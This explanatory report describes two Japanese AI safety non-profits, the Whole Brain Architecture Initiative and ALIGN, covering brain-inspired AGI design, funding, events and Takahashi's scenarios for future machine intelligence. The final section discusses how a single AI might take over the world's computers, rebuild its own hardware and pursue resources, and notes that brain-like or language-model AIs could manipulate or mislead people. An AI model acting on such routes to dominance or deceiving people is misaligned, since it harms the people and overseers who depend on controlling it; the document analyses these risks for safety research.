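# AI alignment organizations in Japan: the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

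## The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and its plan for AI modelled on the brain

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) and the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) are two small Japanese non-profit organizations whose members study how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe for people. WBAI, founded in 2015, promotes the open development of AI whose overall design follows the human brain. Its chair is Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. ALIGN, founded later, builds a research community and informs the public. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, is the clearest link between the two organizations because he helped lead WBAI in its early years as Yamakawa's co-representative.

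Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the broad range of problems humans can, including ones its designers did not foresee. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend and value.

Unlike ALIGN, WBAI wants people to build AGI, and fairly soon. Its leaders have treated this as safety work because they expect a brain-like AI to be easier to live with than other kinds, and an AI built openly by many people to serve more people than one owned by a single company. Whether they are right depends a good deal on exactly what the design copies from the brain.

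### From a seminar to a non-profit

Yamakawa recounted the project's history in *Full Transcript* (2017), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival. As a student in the 1980s he disliked the symbolic AI of the day, in which programmers described the world in symbols and rules, so he took his master's degree in physics instead. He returned to AI in 1989 because of neural networks. He wanted to know how people form their sense of values, which led him to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward which actions to take. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject and moved to Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992.

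Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Yuuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology began the work that became known as "whole brain architecture". They held their first open seminar with Yamakawa on 19 December 2013, and by 2017 the group had more than 4,300 participants on Facebook. Ichisugi, at least, considered the risks early on. In the abstract of *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, Ichisugi (2014) recommended the brain's architecture as a promising route to AGI, which he thought an ageing country would need for labour, and called for regulation to prevent the dangers.

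The funding came from Dwango, an internet company whose main business was a video-sharing site. Its chairman had been staging shogi (Japanese chess) matches between computer programs and professionals, and had watched the professionals find it harder and harder to win. He attended one of the seminars in 2014, and Yamakawa received an offer to run a laboratory, which opened that October as a long-term investment.

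WBAI followed as a non-profit in August 2015. Its purpose, according to *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016), was to support research toward AI with human-like abilities. Dwango's laboratory would develop the technology, while WBAI would promote the field as a whole and try to keep the results from becoming private property. When a newspaper described WBAI as a joint effort of industry and universities, WBAI issued a correction, excerpted on the bookmarking site Hatena. It said that its own board set its policy, that its accounts were separate, and that it intended to make the AI it developed fully public as a rule.

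The organization's stated vision is "a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity", and its stated values are "Study, Imagine and Build". Its mission is to promote the open development of whole brain architecture so that human-friendly AGI becomes a public good. In 2017, it held a seminar every other month, a developers' meeting every other week, and small hackathons. It also shared software, including Life in Silico, which provided an environment where AI could learn and take tests, and BriCA, which let developers connect separate machine-learning modules. WBAI also helped translate the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI, into Japanese.

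### From anatomy to software

Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, assumes that AGI will consist of many machine-learning modules working together. There are so many ways to choose and connect these modules that nobody has the computing power to try them all. The brain is one arrangement that works, so he proposes searching only arrangements that resemble it. He wants a rough wiring plan of the brain, with engineers free to use any algorithm that works for each part. He does not propose simulating a brain as a physical object, which he thinks neuroscience cannot yet support.

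The obstacles to building AI modelled on the brain took some years to identify. In *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (2021), a University of Tokyo press release on the new method, Yamakawa names three: few people know both neuroscience and software, no one can hold the whole literature in mind, and designers have to choose how finely to describe the brain. He proposes splitting the work so that people who know the brain write a design document, the brain reference architecture, and programmers build from it without needing much neuroscience.

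Yamakawa first chooses the level of detail at which to describe the brain. He settles on the uniform circuit, his term for a population of neurons of more or less one type within one region, because whole organs such as the hippocampus are too coarse a guide to behaviour and the chemistry inside a neuron is too fine. This level also suits software. A receiving neuron recognizes biochemically what type of neuron is contacting it, so the signals from one such population count as one kind of message, much as a program passes a named variable from one function to another.

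Designers then collect findings from papers and brain atlases and enter them in the anatomical half of the document, the brain information flow. This is a directed graph whose nodes are circuits and whose arrows are bundles of axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons. Entries record details such as the species, the transmitter chemical, the number of cells and the supporting literature. Yamakawa's worked example is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. The graph for this region includes the striatum's matrix and the substantia nigra pars compacta, with an arrow marked "dopamine" leading out of the latter.

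A programmer cannot tell from the anatomy alone what any circuit computes, so Yamakawa devised the structure-constrained interface decomposition (SCID) method. The designer first records the anatomy, settles on a region and the overall job it does, and confirms that some diagram of software components could turn the region's inputs into its outputs. The designer then breaks that job into smaller functions in as many ways as seem conceivable, provided the functions fit the circuits and arrows on the graph. Finally, the designer rejects every candidate that contradicts findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. The result is a hypothetical component diagram, which forms the functional half of the document.

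For the basal ganglia, the job is to learn from reward which action to take. Computer scientists have a standard scheme for this, actor-critic learning, in which one part of a program chooses actions and another predicts how much reward lies ahead. After each action the program computes a temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received, V(s) is the reward the program had predicted from the old situation s, V(s′) is its prediction from the new situation s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things went better than predicted, and the program becomes more inclined to repeat the action. In Yamakawa's diagram, the striatal matrix corresponds to the component that calculates the value of actions, the substantia nigra to the component that calculates the error δ, and the dopamine arrow to the connection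 that carries it.

This example favours SCID because neuroscientists had already worked out this account of the basal ganglia, which Yamakawa borrows to show what a finished entry looks like. Regions where recordings of neural activity give few clues, which make up most of the brain, are a harder test. Yamakawa reports that the first diagram researchers derived with SCID located the site in the entorhinal cortex responsible for path integration, the running estimate of one's position from one's own movements.

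Engineers then write a module for each component. Learning modules tend to behave in unplanned ways, and a system with many of them is even harder to control, so the engineers start with stand-ins that follow fixed rules and replace them with learning modules one by one. Later, they merge modules from different projects. If two projects have each written a module for the same brain circuit, the shared map shows that the modules correspond, and engineers can keep the more faithful one or design a third that combines their strengths. Merging is important because a program for one task is not general, and Yamakawa is counting on merged modules to carry knowledge from one task to another.

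To check biological plausibility, reviewers ask whether the design document agrees with neuroscience. An anatomical claim generally needs support from at least one peer-reviewed article. Reviewers also ask whether the program matches the document in its structure, the behaviour of its modules and the timing of their activity. For the basal ganglia, they might test whether the error module becomes active when dopamine neurons do. Yamakawa also suggests deliberately destroying a module to see whether the program fails in the same way as a patient with damage to the corresponding brain region.

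The standard is less strict than it sounds. Because neuroscience has many rival hypotheses, Yamakawa accepts contradictory diagrams of the same circuit into the database so as not to narrow the search too early. Designers also combine anatomical data from different species, a result Yamakawa calls "chimeric". They mainly use human data for the neocortex but often rely on data from monkeys and rodents for other regions.

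### Would a brain-like AI share human values?

In 2017 Yamakawa gave the Future of Life Institute two reasons to think that AGI of this kind would be good for people. One reason was that he thought it would be easier to give human behaviour and values to an AI that resembles a human brain, and that people would find such an AI comparatively easy to communicate with even after it had surpassed them. His example is an AI that looks after children and has to understand what a child feels.

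This approach has some merit, because humans are the only generally intelligent agents anyone has observed, and they cope with unfamiliar situations, usually explore without fatal accidents, and cooperate with strangers. Minai (2025) argues in *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* that researchers should base their expectations of AGI's safety much more on what they know of animal and human intelligence. But the same evidence is also a reason to expect trouble, since humans lie and seek power, and some of the most dangerous people have understood others' feelings very well. An AI that understands a child's feelings can use that knowledge to comfort or manipulate the child. Rough equality of strength and dependence on one another help keep most people in check. A superintelligence would be free of both restraints, however closely its design followed the human brain.

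A reference architecture records which circuits connect and what each might compute. In the basal ganglia example, the formula for δ works the same way whatever the reward r is, and nothing in the diagram makes kindness rewarding. Yamakawa nearly concedes this when he describes his laboratory's research on how infants come to understand the physical world. He told the interviewers that an AI will not grow as a human does unless it acquires such knowledge as a child does. The same presumably applies to values. Human motivation is also harder to copy because some of the circuits most involved in it lie outside the neocortex, where the anatomical data often come from other mammals.

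In the interview, Yamakawa does not address the objection that an AI modelled on the brain could share human vices. He comes closest in his 2021 paper, which suggests that findings on human cognitive impairment might help with problem behaviour in brain-inspired AI. This treats misconduct as a malfunction, but plenty of human deceit comes from people with healthy brains.

A more modest version of the argument is more convincing. If each module has a known job and a known counterpart in the brain, engineers may be able to see which part has gone wrong, which is hard to do in a large network trained as one piece. Yamakawa and colleagues have begun to work on this. According to the programme of ICONIP 2025 (2025), a neural-network conference in Okinawa, they presented a paper that November on interpretable anomaly detection in a model of spatial cognition that imitates the hippocampal formation.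 It was part of a session called "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired AI". In *Invitation to Submit*, Yamakawa (2025) had asked for work on interpretability, ethical alignment and methods for ensuring safety. In 2017 he had presented an affinity with humans as a merit of the approach, but in the later call he seems to treat safety as something researchers still have to supply. Even in the modest version, the label on each module is a hypothesis, and a module that learns can change until its label no longer describes what it does.

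### Openness and the small room

Yamakawa's other reason is that it would be hard for anyone to claim ownership of something so many people had built, since neuroscience provides everyone with the same wiring plan and developers anywhere can contribute to a shared platform. He says this depends on the community successfully controlling the development, but says little about how it would do so.

The difficulty appears in the same interview, when the Future of Life Institute asked him about threats to human survival. He compared the past to a large field where everyone carries a bamboo spear, and the future to a very small room full of bombs. He said ten people in the room can watch and trust one another, but ten billion cannot. He ranked growth in the number of decision-makers able to destroy everyone as the greatest danger. He suggested measuring this danger by counting them, estimating how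 many would want to do so, and calculating a half-life for humanity.

If N actors each have a small, independent chance p of pushing the button in any year, humanity's half-life is about 0.69/(Np) years. Yamakawa mentions a model with ten million people. If each has an arbitrary one-in-a-billion chance per year, the half-life is about 69 years. Publishing a dangerous AGI for anyone to run raises N, and with a hundred million people the half-life falls to about seven years.

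Yamakawa does not connect the two passages. He does mention remedies, including a network kill switch for AI in the cloud, AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and control by international bodies. Such a kill switch is little use against software that people run on their own machines. He also expected that a human-level AGI might match all of humanity within days or months, which would leave almost no time to move from an open policy to a closed one. He acknowledged that a good strategy for complete safety "remains elusive".

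Secrecy is also risky. A company or state that held AGI alone would be a serious danger, and outsiders can find faults in a published design that its owners miss. But AGI could be a public good without being available for anyone to download. An international body could own it, share out what it produces and restrict who operates it. WBAI's mission allows for that arrangement, though its early promise to make its AI fully public does not fit it well. In 2015 Yamakawa pictured an ecosystem of enhanced humans and public AIs that would be too complex for anyone to understand fully, but whose basic direction humans would still control. He has since come to think that such control may fail.

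### Language models got there first

WBAI's official goal in 2017 was to achieve AGI by around 2030, the average of estimates by people involved in the organization. Yamakawa had given 2023 as his own estimate in a survey in 2011 or 2012. These guesses have held up well on timing, but not on how AGI would be built. The most capable general AI of 2026 comes from large language models, networks that engineers train on vast amounts of text and then refine with further training. These systems write software, do research-level mathematics and answer questions on almost any subject, and their builders did not model their design on the brain. In 2021 Yamakawa briefly mentioned OpenAI's "remarkable language model results" in a survey of a field with at least 72 AGI projects.

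This is awkward for the search argument. Yamakawa had reasoned that the space of possible designs was too large to explore without the brain as a guide, and engineers got a long way by making one fairly uniform kind of network much bigger and giving it more data. The argument from affinity suffers as well, because models that learn from human writing converse with people easily without brain-like wiring. (They can mislead people easily too, so ease of communication was never much of a guarantee.)

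Yamakawa's roadmap for WBAI has four milestones: an anatomical graph of nearly the whole brain, component diagrams for the same area, integrated software that covers it, and a search for AGI by running and testing that software in a virtual environment. The data arrive one brain region at a time. The University of Tokyo's *Publications* page lists a July 2024 reference architecture for part of one hippocampal field, CA1, and its surroundings. With work at that scale, WBAI looks unlikely to have integrated whole-brain software by 2030, though better tools could speed up the work.

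Some of those tools are language models. Yuta Ashihara, Yamakawa and colleagues have built a database that uses dialogue prompts to extract descriptions of brain regions and their connections from neuroscience papers, a literature too large for anyone to read. The University of Tokyo includes the project in its *研究業績*, a list of research output. WBAI has also held an event, announced on Hatena, about reaching AGI through brain science and through foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. One of the three papers in the 2025 safety session applied a brain-inspired analysis to agents built on language models.

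Rao and colleagues (2025) go further in that direction. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, they propose keeping foundation models and adding brain-inspired components, which they hope will make AI safer and more interpretable. If that works, brain science would improve an existing design without anyone having to complete the whole map first.

A whole-brain plan may have the most left to offer in robotics, since a robot has to combine perception, memory and movement in one body. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (Taniguchi, Yamakawa, Nagai and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to robots by expressing the modules as probabilistic models, which gives engineers a common mathematical form for connecting them. Akira Taniguchi of Ritsumeikan University was still working through examples and obstacles in the 2025 talk *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent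 Robots*.

### WBAI's work in 2025 and 2026

He gave that talk at WBAI's third international workshop, on 24 November 2025, the last day of the Okinawa conference. ICONIP 2025's *2025 ICONIP Workshop* (2025) lists Yamakawa and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji as the organizers. Four days earlier, they and Yudai Suzuki taught a three-hour tutorial in which participants learned to draw the anatomical graphs and component diagrams and practised reviewing other people's. The safety session that afternoon lasted an hour. In May 2025, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) also presented work at the annual conference of Japan's AI society, where Yamakawa listed both the University of Tokyo and WBAI as his affiliations.

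Funding for this work has been modest. A grant from Japan's education ministry and support from Dwango paid for the work behind the 2021 paper. In October 2022, Yamakawa, Fukawa and Tawatsuji (2022) opened a crowdfunding campaign that offered progress reports for 330 to 3,300 yen a month. In March 2025, Yamakawa posted that he had not written the February report because there were no supporters to read it. The campaign was scheduled to run until the end of October 2025, and its public tally shows one supporter, at the lowest rate.

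WBAI also gives a yearly Incentive Award, a certificate and 50,000 yen (a few hundred dollars), for contributions to brain-inspired AGI. The 2025 award went to Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University and to Meysam Hashemi of Aix-Marseille University and the French medical research institute INSERM. Nayebi uses embodied agents and whole-brain data to reverse-engineer natural intelligence. Hashemi fits whole-brain models to the wiring of individual patients, which sounds closer to medicine than to AGI and suggests that WBAI interprets its remit broadly.

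Yamakawa extended the deadline for the 2026 award to 31 May after finding that the application form had stopped working properly (Yamakawa, 2026, *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*). He planned to hold the award ceremony at the 11th Whole Brain Architecture Symposium in the summer or autumn of 2026. It is unclear whether the symposium has taken place or who won.

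## The AI Alignment Network: founders, teaching, translation and funding

ALIGN grew out of contacts between WBAI, safety researchers abroad and Araya, a Tokyo neuroscience and AI company that Ryota Kanai founded and runs. Ayako Fukui of Araya worked with WBAI on the 2017 translation of the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles, 23 short statements about AI research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. WBAI said in its announcement, excerpted on Hatena Bookmark, that the principles had greatly influenced its philosophy and that people in Japan ought to know them.

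### The 2023 conference

In March 2023, Araya and Conjecture, a London AI safety company, hosted the two-day Japan Alignment Conference in Tokyo. They wanted to bring together AI safety researchers from Japan and the West, who had worked mostly apart. According to the conference's *Event details* (2023), the first day introduced the alignment problem and included a conversation between Kanai and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute. On the second day, participants gave talks, including Yamakawa on "digital sapience" and Kanai on consciousness and intelligence. Small groups then discussed research proposals, careers and funding.

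The hosts had planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part: 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, covered the costs. In a survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned about alignment, while the Western visitors tended to find the event less useful. Surveys taken just after an event are weak evidence of what people do later, but the conference did have some practical results. Participants set up a Slack channel that soon had nearly 150 members, some began translating texts on alignment, and Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time.

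Some participants had trouble following the arguments. The organizers attributed this to language and to different starting assumptions, and suggested that ideas from Buddhism and Shinto lead Japanese thinkers to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and aligned by default. One weekend is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and it fits Yamakawa poorly, since he has spent years working on what people should do if they lose control of AI. Another complaint came from a participant who said that nobody they spoke to had ever built or run a system on which lives depended, such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The participant thought that more concrete arguments should be well received in a country known for avoiding risk.

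Conjecture's staff did not claim to know whether the conference had worked. They thought more such events would probably not be worth their time if this one failed to start a lasting conversation in Japan. A conversation did continue, and Kanai was one of the people who kept it going, but it is hard to say how much of it would have happened without the conference. AI Safety Tokyo, a separate volunteer group, had already started meeting regularly that January.

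### Founding and directors

Takahashi's slides, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024), say that ALIGN was "established Sep. 2024", which cannot be right. He presented the organization two months earlier, on 30 June 2024, at a public forum in Yokohama, where he spoke between the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the programme in OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024). The slides also date the Future of Life Institute to 2024, although it had interviewed Yamakawa in 2017, so Takahashi evidently did not check the years carefully.

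He probably meant September 2023. By the time of the forum, ALIGN already had webinars, study groups and about 100 active members, and a later paper cites the organization under 2023. The wrong year may also have persisted because ALIGN held a symposium in September 2024 to celebrate its establishment. At the symposium, speakers from the government's AI Safety Institute and the AI Governance Association, which represents industry, said they wanted to work with ALIGN.

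ALIGN has five leaders, according to the slides. Takahashi, the chair, is a project professor at Keio University and leads a laboratory at RIKEN, a national research institute, where he works on using AI to do science. Kanai is the co-founder. The directors are Yamakawa, Ippei Fujisawa and Yusuke Hayashi. Fujisawa is a physicist and AI researcher at Araya. Hayashi studied the physics of black holes and the early universe before joining the Bank of Japan, according to his profile in CCBT's *Hayashi Yusuke*. Since Kanai and Fujisawa both work at Araya, and Takahashi still listed WBAI among his affiliations in 2024, ALIGN began as something close to a joint project of Araya and WBAI, the older non-profit.

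Ryuichi Maruyama ran ALIGN's operations as tentative chief operating officer, a title he still had a year later. *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New Horizons in AI Alignment"), a June 2025 talk (Hayashi, 2025), listed the same five leaders. By then Hayashi was chief research officer of a company called Humanity Brain. Dan Hendrycks, founder of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, had been an outside adviser to ALIGN since at least 2024. By the time of the talk, David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, was also an adviser.

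The leadership seems to have changed little since. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, counted six board members in *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan* (2026), without naming them. The five leaders and Maruyama would make six. On 1 January 2026, ALIGN added a sub-group, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, to study how humans and AIs could live together. Yamakawa chairs it, and Hayashi sits on its council. *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”* (Yamakawa, 2026) still lists Hayashi as a director of ALIGN.

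### Why an alignment group in Japan?

Takahashi's case for ALIGN starts from the fact that few people in Japan paid attention to catastrophic risks from future AI systems, and few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. Japan already had a good deal of discussion about AI, but most of it concerned harms from existing systems, such as bias, false information and breaches of copyright or privacy. Academics had held meetings on AI and society since 2015. The communications ministry drafted guidelines for AI research in 2017, with Takahashi as one of its experts. In 2023 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on AI among the G7 countries, and in 2024 it opened the world's third government AI safety institute.

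He considered this a missed opportunity because Japan has many researchers who could take up the subject. As the only Asian member of the G7, it also has a prominent place in international talks on AI, which he thought needed more geographical and cultural variety. So his goal for ALIGN over the next year and a half was to make alignment and safety "a normal part of public discussion, research, and policy consideration in Japan".

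The companies building the most capable AI are outside Japan, and they decide how to train it. In his 2025 talk, Hayashi said that Japan was not even on the track in the race to AGI, which he saw as a contest between San Francisco and the Beijing–Shanghai region. He also thought that alignment becomes a serious subject only for governments and companies that intend to build AGI.

He answered that outsiders can still do useful research. He pointed out that OpenAI had invited outside researchers to test the safety of its o3 model before release, and that the risks the company cited had come from work by outside bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute. He also asked whose values an aligned AI would follow. If only Americans and Chinese do the work, he expects American and Chinese priorities to come first.

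Hayashi is right that people can find faults in a frontier model without owning one, but his examples are organizations with paid staff and access to the models, and ALIGN has neither on anything like that scale. Japan's many researchers are not much help either if none of them can get paid to switch to alignment. Takahashi's G7 argument depends less on money, but the government represents Japan in those talks, so ALIGN would have to persuade officials to affect what Japan says there.

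ALIGN also defines alignment more broadly than most laboratories do. For existing individual models, Takahashi sees the task as making them follow the intentions of their users and developers and preventing misuse. For future models, it is controlling systems that are more capable and act more on their own. At the level of society, he wants people and AI systems, eventually including AGIs, to form a harmonious whole. This breadth gives social scientists and artificial life researchers a reason to join alongside engineers, which probably helps with recruitment. It also makes it hard to say what ALIGN would count as completing its work.

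### Talks, study groups and a course

ALIGN's most regular public activity has been its webinars, mostly with researchers from abroad. In the second, in about May 2024, Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, spoke about how AI might serve people with different values. ALIGN ran it with the group AI Alignment Talk from Japan, and 22 people attended, according to the AI Alignment Network's *#2 Tan Zhi Xuan on the pluralism in AI Alignment*. A few weeks later, Takahashi's Yokohama slides included both Tan's definition of alignment, which is about AI acting in people's collective interests, and a British government definition about developers' intentions.

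On 25 January 2025 Allison Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute in the United States, spoke on differential technology development, the idea of speeding up technologies that make people safer so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. Thirty-five people attended, according to the AI Alignment Network's *ALIGN Webinar #13 with Allison Duettmann* (2025).

Vanessa Kosoy's webinar drew more people with a much harder subject, infra-Bayesian physicalism. Theories of learning usually describe the world from the point of view of an agent receiving observations. Kosoy instead describes it by which computations are taking place, independently of any observer, and hopes to build on this a theory of how an AI could learn human values without being misled by perverse incentives. The AI Alignment Network's *ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy* lists 61 attendees. All these attendance figures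 come from event sign-up pages, so fewer people may have watched live. Kosoy and Duettmann each had an hour, spoke in English and took questions in Japanese. Koskinen reports that ALIGN was holding monthly panel talks by 2026.

Ryan Kidd advised ALIGN in June 2024. He helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. It had trained 213 people by then, but none of its participants at the time came from Japan. When Maruyama asked what a new organization should do if AGI might be only three years away, Kidd recommended teaching two existing courses in Japanese: AI Safety Fundamentals, an introduction, and ARENA, which teaches the programming that safety research requires. He also suggested funding local and visiting researchers and giving them a shared office. Maruyama replied that few people in Japan were strongly interested in alignment, and that ALIGN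 could help find more.

ALIGN had already planned the first of these, an introductory course due to start on 10 July 2024. Takahashi described it as the first course on alignment in Japanese. Another group, TARA Tokyo, has since brought the ARENA training to Japan. Other people are still working on a shared office in Tokyo.

Members have also met in study groups on AI governance, mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network) and Guaranteed Safe AI, which is research aimed at mathematical guarantees of how a system will behave. ALIGN ran a contest for scenarios of a future with superintelligence with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Japan's main academic society for AI. Its plans for late July 2024 were a session at a robot ethics conference and an appearance at Funding the Commons Tokyo, a meeting for funders of public goods. Takahashi had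 also announced a "flagship event" for 9 September, which was probably the symposium held that month.

Much of ALIGN's value to newcomers may lie in its Slack workspace, where people discuss alignment mainly in Japanese. Newcomers can ask knowledgeable people questions in their own language, which translated texts alone don't allow. Takahashi counted about 100 active members there in June 2024, and Hayashi counted more than 290 community members a year later. The community grew, but probably by less than the difference between these counts, because Hayashi's may include inactive members.

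Takahashi's year and a half ended around the close of 2025. Researchers in Japan now have regular places to discuss alignment, partly thanks to ALIGN. The wider goal is still far off. Koskinen wrote in 2026 that Japanese politicians and the public had hardly heard of existential risks from AI, and that decision-makers who wanted to learn more lacked material in Japanese. He bases this on his own contacts rather than a survey, but he is well placed to notice any change.

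### Seats on a ministry panel

Two of ALIGN's leaders have served on a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications panel on AI and society. The ministry's *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025) lists Takahashi, with ALIGN among his titles, and Yamakawa, as head of WBAI, as members as of March 2025. The government's AI Safety Institute attends as an observer. Takahashi was also on the ministry's sub-panel on AI governance in October 2024.

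The ministry's August 2026 list of panel members still includes Yamakawa but not Takahashi. This isn't necessarily a judgement on ALIGN, because the panel had shrunk from 36 members to 25, and Takahashi may still be on the sub-panel. His seat was also a poor measure of ALIGN's influence, since he had been advising the ministry for years before ALIGN existed. Most of the other members came from large companies and universities, so two people worried about superintelligence were unlikely to set the panel's direction.

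### Volunteers without a budget

ALIGN has a budget of roughly zero, according to Koskinen, who spent about 120 hours going through the finances and grant applications of AI safety groups in Japan. He gives the same estimate for his own group. Both want to expand but cannot pay anyone to do the work. Shiba AI Lab, which has about 35 researchers who have presented at leading machine-learning conferences, also has almost no money. AGI Hub, one of the better-funded non-profits he lists, has $1,250 a month for a single employee.

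He estimates that Japanese groups and independent researchers would need about $2.1 million more in 2027 to do their most effective work. The money could take them from the equivalent of 2.5 full-time jobs to 44. That is about $51,000 for each added job, whereas Koskinen puts the full cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan at $60,000. The plan therefore seems to depend on hiring junior researchers or paying less than the going rate, with nothing left for rent or events. Even so, hiring in Japan would be cheap, since he puts the cost of an entry-level researcher in the United States at $105,000 or more. His minimum, enough to clear the worst bottlenecks, is $426,000.

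Koskinen has an interest in these figures because he runs one of the groups that would benefit. He discloses this at the top of his post and has published the spreadsheet behind the figures. His claim that the groups have no money is credible, because he knows most of them and the others could easily correct him. His expectation that $2.1 million would raise Japan's impact at least tenfold is much less credible, and he gives no measure of impact to test it against.

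Some money for this kind of work is available abroad. Kidd told ALIGN that a grant platform had given him $250,000 that year to distribute to promising projects, and that he had spent only about $41,000. According to Koskinen, little foreign funding reaches Japan partly because a Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours of work to win, and volunteers have to find those hours in their spare time. Many think their chances are poor, some do not know that foreign funders exist, and others have plans that are still too vague. Visa, tax or banking rules prevent a few from accepting foreign money at all. People close to Koskinen had submitted 20 to 25 applications that year, and only tiny ones for venue fees had succeeded. He knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan to do safety research, found no funding after six months and left the field.

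The latest supplementary budget for Japan's AI Safety Institute was 8.8 billion yen, or about $56 million, up from 380 million yen the year before. The $2.1 million that Koskinen wants is less than 4% of that budget. But the institute has no grant programme, and it needs money to grow from the 31 staff it had in April 2026 to the roughly 200 that the prime minister had told it to aim for. The government's spending on outside safety research goes through schemes designed for companies and consortia.

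Koskinen adds that the officials above the institute mainly want investment in AI, that its reporting rules make small payments expensive, and that many of its leaders also work as executives at large technology companies. The career summary in *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* (Murakami, 2025) partly supports his account. Akiko Murakami has directed the institute since April 2024 while working as a senior executive at SOMPO, where she became the group's chief data officer a year later. She also sits on several government committees. SOMPO is an insurance group, not a technology company, so her case supports his point about divided time more than his suspicion of divided loyalties.

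The post includes no response from the institute or any funder, and Koskinen's account of the institute comes from people who work there or know it well. He credits the institute with making Japan a neutral party in international talks on AI safety, which might one day help the United States and China cooperate. Two years after its representative spoke at the founding symposium about working with ALIGN, the institute's cooperation with the non-profits consists mostly of joint events.

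He proposes a new non-profit that would apply to foreign funders on everyone's behalf and pass the money on. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. With a shared fund, they would write only 20, and the fund would write five. However, one weak application from the fund could ruin all 20 people's chances with a funder, and because the community is so small, the fund's staff would often be judging their friends.

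This may not need a new organization. ALIGN is already an incorporated association, and its *Donate to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter* explains how donors can earmark donations to ALIGN for the chapter. Passing foreign grants on to independent researchers would be a bigger job with more paperwork, and someone at ALIGN would have to do it unpaid until the first grant arrived.

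## Research and views on AI risk of Takahashi, Hayashi and Kanai

Five years before ALIGN existed, its chair was already trying to work out what might stop a single AI from taking over the world. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sorts the long-term results of AI development into four scenarios. (This is his English version of a paper he presented in Japanese in 2018.)

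### Four futures and the limits between them

In the upper-bound scenario, machines stay below human level and never learn to act without instructions. In the ecosystem scenario, machines act on their own. They come to depend on one another, and people come to depend on them, until nobody can switch them off, much as nobody can switch off the internet today. No AI in this scenario can grow strong enough to dominate the rest. In the multipolar scenario, an AI could grow that strong, but treaties or rivals hold it back for now. In the singleton scenario, one AI improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

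Whether the world leaves the upper-bound scenario depends on whether machines become autonomous. Takahashi knows of no physical law against this, since a machine that computes what a brain computes should be able to do what a brain does, but in 2018 he could not tell whether anyone would develop such a machine at a realistic cost. He also thought people might get there indirectly, by first building a limited machine that is good at improving its own design. This is much easier if the design is modular, because the machine can then improve one module at a time instead of searching through every possible complete design. Once machines can work unsupervised, he expects businesses to use them almost everywhere. AI agents now work alone on long tasks, so the upper-bound scenario looks much less likely than it did in 2018.

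Getting from an ecosystem to a singleton is harder, and Takahashi's argument here is based on physics. Erasing one bit of information takes at least k_BT ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. He estimates that an arithmetic operation on a conventional computer must therefore use roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and that a brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts. He concludes that going far beyond human performance will take a lot of energy. That may be so, but by these figures a computer at the physical limit could match a brain on a hundredth of a watt, and one large power station could run a hundred billion such computers.

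Time is a tighter constraint. To improve its hardware, an AI has to test new devices, and experiments run at the speed of the physical processes involved. Simulating new physics in enough detail usually takes even longer. Extra computing power also improves prediction only slowly. If each additional variable doubles the work of predicting what a rival will do, an AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power can take only about ten more variables into account. Finally, an AI spread over a large area is slowed by the time its signals take to travel. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, so a planet-sized AI that had to consult all its parts would react about as slowly as a person.

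Takahashi sees two ways past these limits. An AI could take over most of the world's computers, though it would have to overcome both its rivals and the signal delays. Or it could keep rebuilding its own hardware and turn a small lead into an exponential one. Luck also matters, because an AI that happens to get briefly ahead might make its lead permanent before the others catch up. Whether the world stays multipolar may depend on whether designers can limit AI's pursuit of resources. He expects AI to pursue them because more computers and sensors would improve its predictions, and better predictions help with almost any goal.

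These arguments are reasons to doubt that one AI would suddenly defeat many others of similar strength, but they are much weaker reasons to think people would be safe. People react slowly compared with any computer, and an AI could push them aside without having an answer to every possible move. In the ecosystem scenario, people could lose control without any single AI winning.

### Single models and whole societies

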